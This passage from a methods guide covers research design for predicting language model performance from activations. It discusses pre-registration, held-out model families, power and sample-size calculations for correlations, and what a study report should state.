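This design has a precedent in predictions from benchmark scores rather than activations. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) included pre-registered predictions, and a revision four months later updated the results with models released in the meantime.

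A study should score new models separately from the old ones used to make its choices. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) looked for five benchmarks, out of 14, whose average ranks models in nearly the same order as all 14 do. It chose the five using the oldest models with a known release date and then left the choice unchanged. After newer models were added, the choice was still at the 99.9th percentile of all 2,002 possible choices, but 126 of the 181 models in that comparison had been used to make the choice. On the 55 newer models alone, it was only at the 88th percentile. The five benchmarks still ranked those models well, with a correlation of 0.989, but random choices also do well on these data.

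The number of new families limits what the team can conclude. If effective rank adds no predictive information beyond model size, the regression that includes it has at most about an even chance of predicting each new family better than the regression on size alone. At even odds, it would do better on four out of four families by luck 1 time in 16, and on five out of five 1 time in 32, so the team needs at least five new families for a result at the 5 per cent level. The team should use these models only once, as with any test set.

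### How many models are enough?

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. To detect a true correlation $\rho$ with 80 per cent power in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, Fisher's approximation gives

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}\right)^2$$

For $\rho = 0.5$, this is $3 + (2.80/0.549)^2$, or about 29 models. A worked example in *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G\*Power software* gives the same number.

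A sample large enough to detect a correlation can be too small to measure it precisely. With 29 models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.73. Researchers can instead choose a sample size that gives an interval of the width they want, as *Sample size determination for correlations* (2024) does. For an interval of about ±0.1, the usual approximation is $n = (1.96(1-\rho^2)/0.1)^2$, which gives 216 models for $\rho = 0.5$.

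| True correlation | Models to detect it | Models for an interval of about ±0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 85 | 318 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 216 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 50 |

With 12 independent models, the team would have 80 per cent power to detect a correlation only if it were 0.73 or more. But its models are related. If effective rank and the scores both have an intraclass correlation of 0.8 within families, the 12 models are equivalent to about five independent ones, and the correlation would have to be about 0.95 for the same power. Under the same assumption, the team would need about 66 models from 22 families to match 29 independent ones.

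Some areas have enough model families. Ok and colleagues grouped 231 vision-language models on a public leaderboard by name into 95 families, 53 of which had only one model. The number of independent families is probably much lower, though, because developers often build such models on the same few language models.

These formulas apply to a single fixed statistic. A predictor with several fitted weights also needs enough models to learn them. Ok and colleagues measured this by predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on 13 or 14 others. They fitted a ridge regression to between 1 and 128 models and tested it on the rest, averaging over 30 random splits. The table gives the average absolute error on a 0-to-1 scale for four tests that involve images:

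| Models used for fitting | MMT-Bench | ScienceQA | TextVQA | BLINK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.168 | 0.211 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.074 | 0.117 | 0.169 | 0.079 |
| 8 | 0.061 | 0.103 | 0.139 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.058 |
| 32 | 0.044 | 0.071 | 0.111 | 0.054 |
| 64 | 0.039 | 0.065 | 0.102 | 0.049 |
| 128 | 0.039 | 0.062 | – | 0.047 |

The first 16 models accounted for 77 to 85 per cent of the total fall in error, and doubling the number from 64 to 128 hardly helped. Some of the early improvement has nothing to do with the predictors. A regression fitted to one model can only guess that model's score for all the others. If scores are normally distributed, always guessing the true average instead would reduce this error by 29 per cent.

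The team can't assume that 64 models would be enough for activations. Benchmark scores correlate strongly with each other, and there were only 13 or 14 of them, while an activation vector has thousands of dimensions. The random splits also put models from the same families in both the training and test sets. A probe trained on full activation vectors and tested on new families would probably have a higher error and need more models before the error levels off. The team could plot error against the number of training models for its own predictor. If the error is still falling at 12 models, adding more would probably help.

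### When there are no more models

A team that can't find more models can change the question, make its own models, search less or claim less.

A study with too little data for a locked test set could switch to predicting results on individual items. It would then have enough data to set aside a test set, and a colleague could keep the answers until the analysis is final. But success at this task wouldn't show that effective rank, or any other statistic, can predict a new model's overall score.

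Training many models with different random seeds provides independent samples that share the same architecture and data, as in Yang and Park's study of 278 transformers. Each model adds to the compute needed, so in practice the models have to be small. Using existing collections takes less compute, but a study of ten public versions of a Pythia model has 80 per cent power only to detect correlations of about 0.79 or more. Differences between seeds may also have other causes than differences between model families, so a statistic that predicts differences between seeds may not predict those between families.

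A result that is consistent across two small model sizes can still be wrong for a larger one. Hollowell compared Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. In all six models, the main direction of variation among the emotion vectors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.78 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, so the 2B model would have been a good substitute for the 27B model on this measure. Hollowell also tested how early in the network an emotion's vector points to the word for that emotion, and here the largest size differed. In the 2B and 9B models, the typical word was among the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens from the first layer. In the 27B models, this happened only halfway through the network.

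Size may not explain that difference, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one but trained the 27B model from scratch. Either way, a team that relies on small models should check its result on at least a few large ones, and limit its claim to small models if it can't.

Testing a single feature chosen in advance requires no extra resources and allows a much weaker correlation to be significant. With 12 independent models, the correlation must be at least 0.58 in absolute value for one pre-specified feature, but about 0.85 for the best of 100 independent features, after correcting for the number of tries. However, the team may pick the wrong layer or statistic and miss a real effect.

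The team can also report the finding as exploratory. The paper will then make a weaker claim and may be harder to publish, but other researchers can still test the formula on their own models if the team publishes it in full.

### Does pre-registration slow research down?

Most probing research is exploratory. Researchers look at plots, notice something odd and quickly try another layer. If they had to register each step in advance, they would find fewer things worth testing. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises the fast turnaround of language-processing research as an objection to preregistration, and a model may be out of date before peer reviewers approve the study plan.

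The usual reply is that exploratory work doesn't need registering, because it produces hypotheses and only the later study that tests one needs a plan. In the worked case, the team can explore its 12 models freely, as long as it says so and fixes the formula before testing new families. The delay comes from waiting for new models to be released, and writing the plan adds little to it. But the boundary between exploring and testing isn't always clear. A researcher may find a hypothesis in an old paper after seeing her own results, and researchers debate whether such a hypothesis counts as prior.

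*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) offers a short template for a pre-registration plan and reports interviews with machine learning researchers who tried it on a sample prediction task. Several might have reported biased performance if they hadn't followed the plan, but interviews alone don't show how large the benefit is.

A plan can also leave some details undecided. Hollowell settled some, including one of the tests, after measuring the models but before grading the registered comparisons, and reports when each decision was made. A plan with a list of deviations is still much more informative than no plan, because readers can see which choices the data might have influenced.

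In item-level studies, a locked test set with thousands of questions gives most of the protection against overfitting, and pre-registering a detailed plan adds less. Pre-registration matters more in model-level studies, which rarely have enough data for a locked test set.

### What to report

| A report should state | In the worked case |
| --- | --- |
| The intended use | Screening models from unfamiliar developers |
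| The number of independent samples | 12 models from 4 families, however many prompts each model read |
| The outcome | Accuracy on a named benchmark version, with all settings |
| The baselines and controls | Model size, and untrained copies of the models |
| Every choice, including abandoned ones | Six candidates inside the folds, plus the statistics and layers tried earlier |
| The split | One family left out at a time, in both loops |
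| The score | $R^2_{\text{gain}}$ from pooled errors, and the error for each family |
| The permutation test | Whole families exchanged, 24 arrangements, smallest possible p-value 0.042 |
| What the researchers fixed, and when | Plan written after seeing the 12 scores but before any later model, with all deviations |
| The test on new models | Number of new families, and the result for each one |
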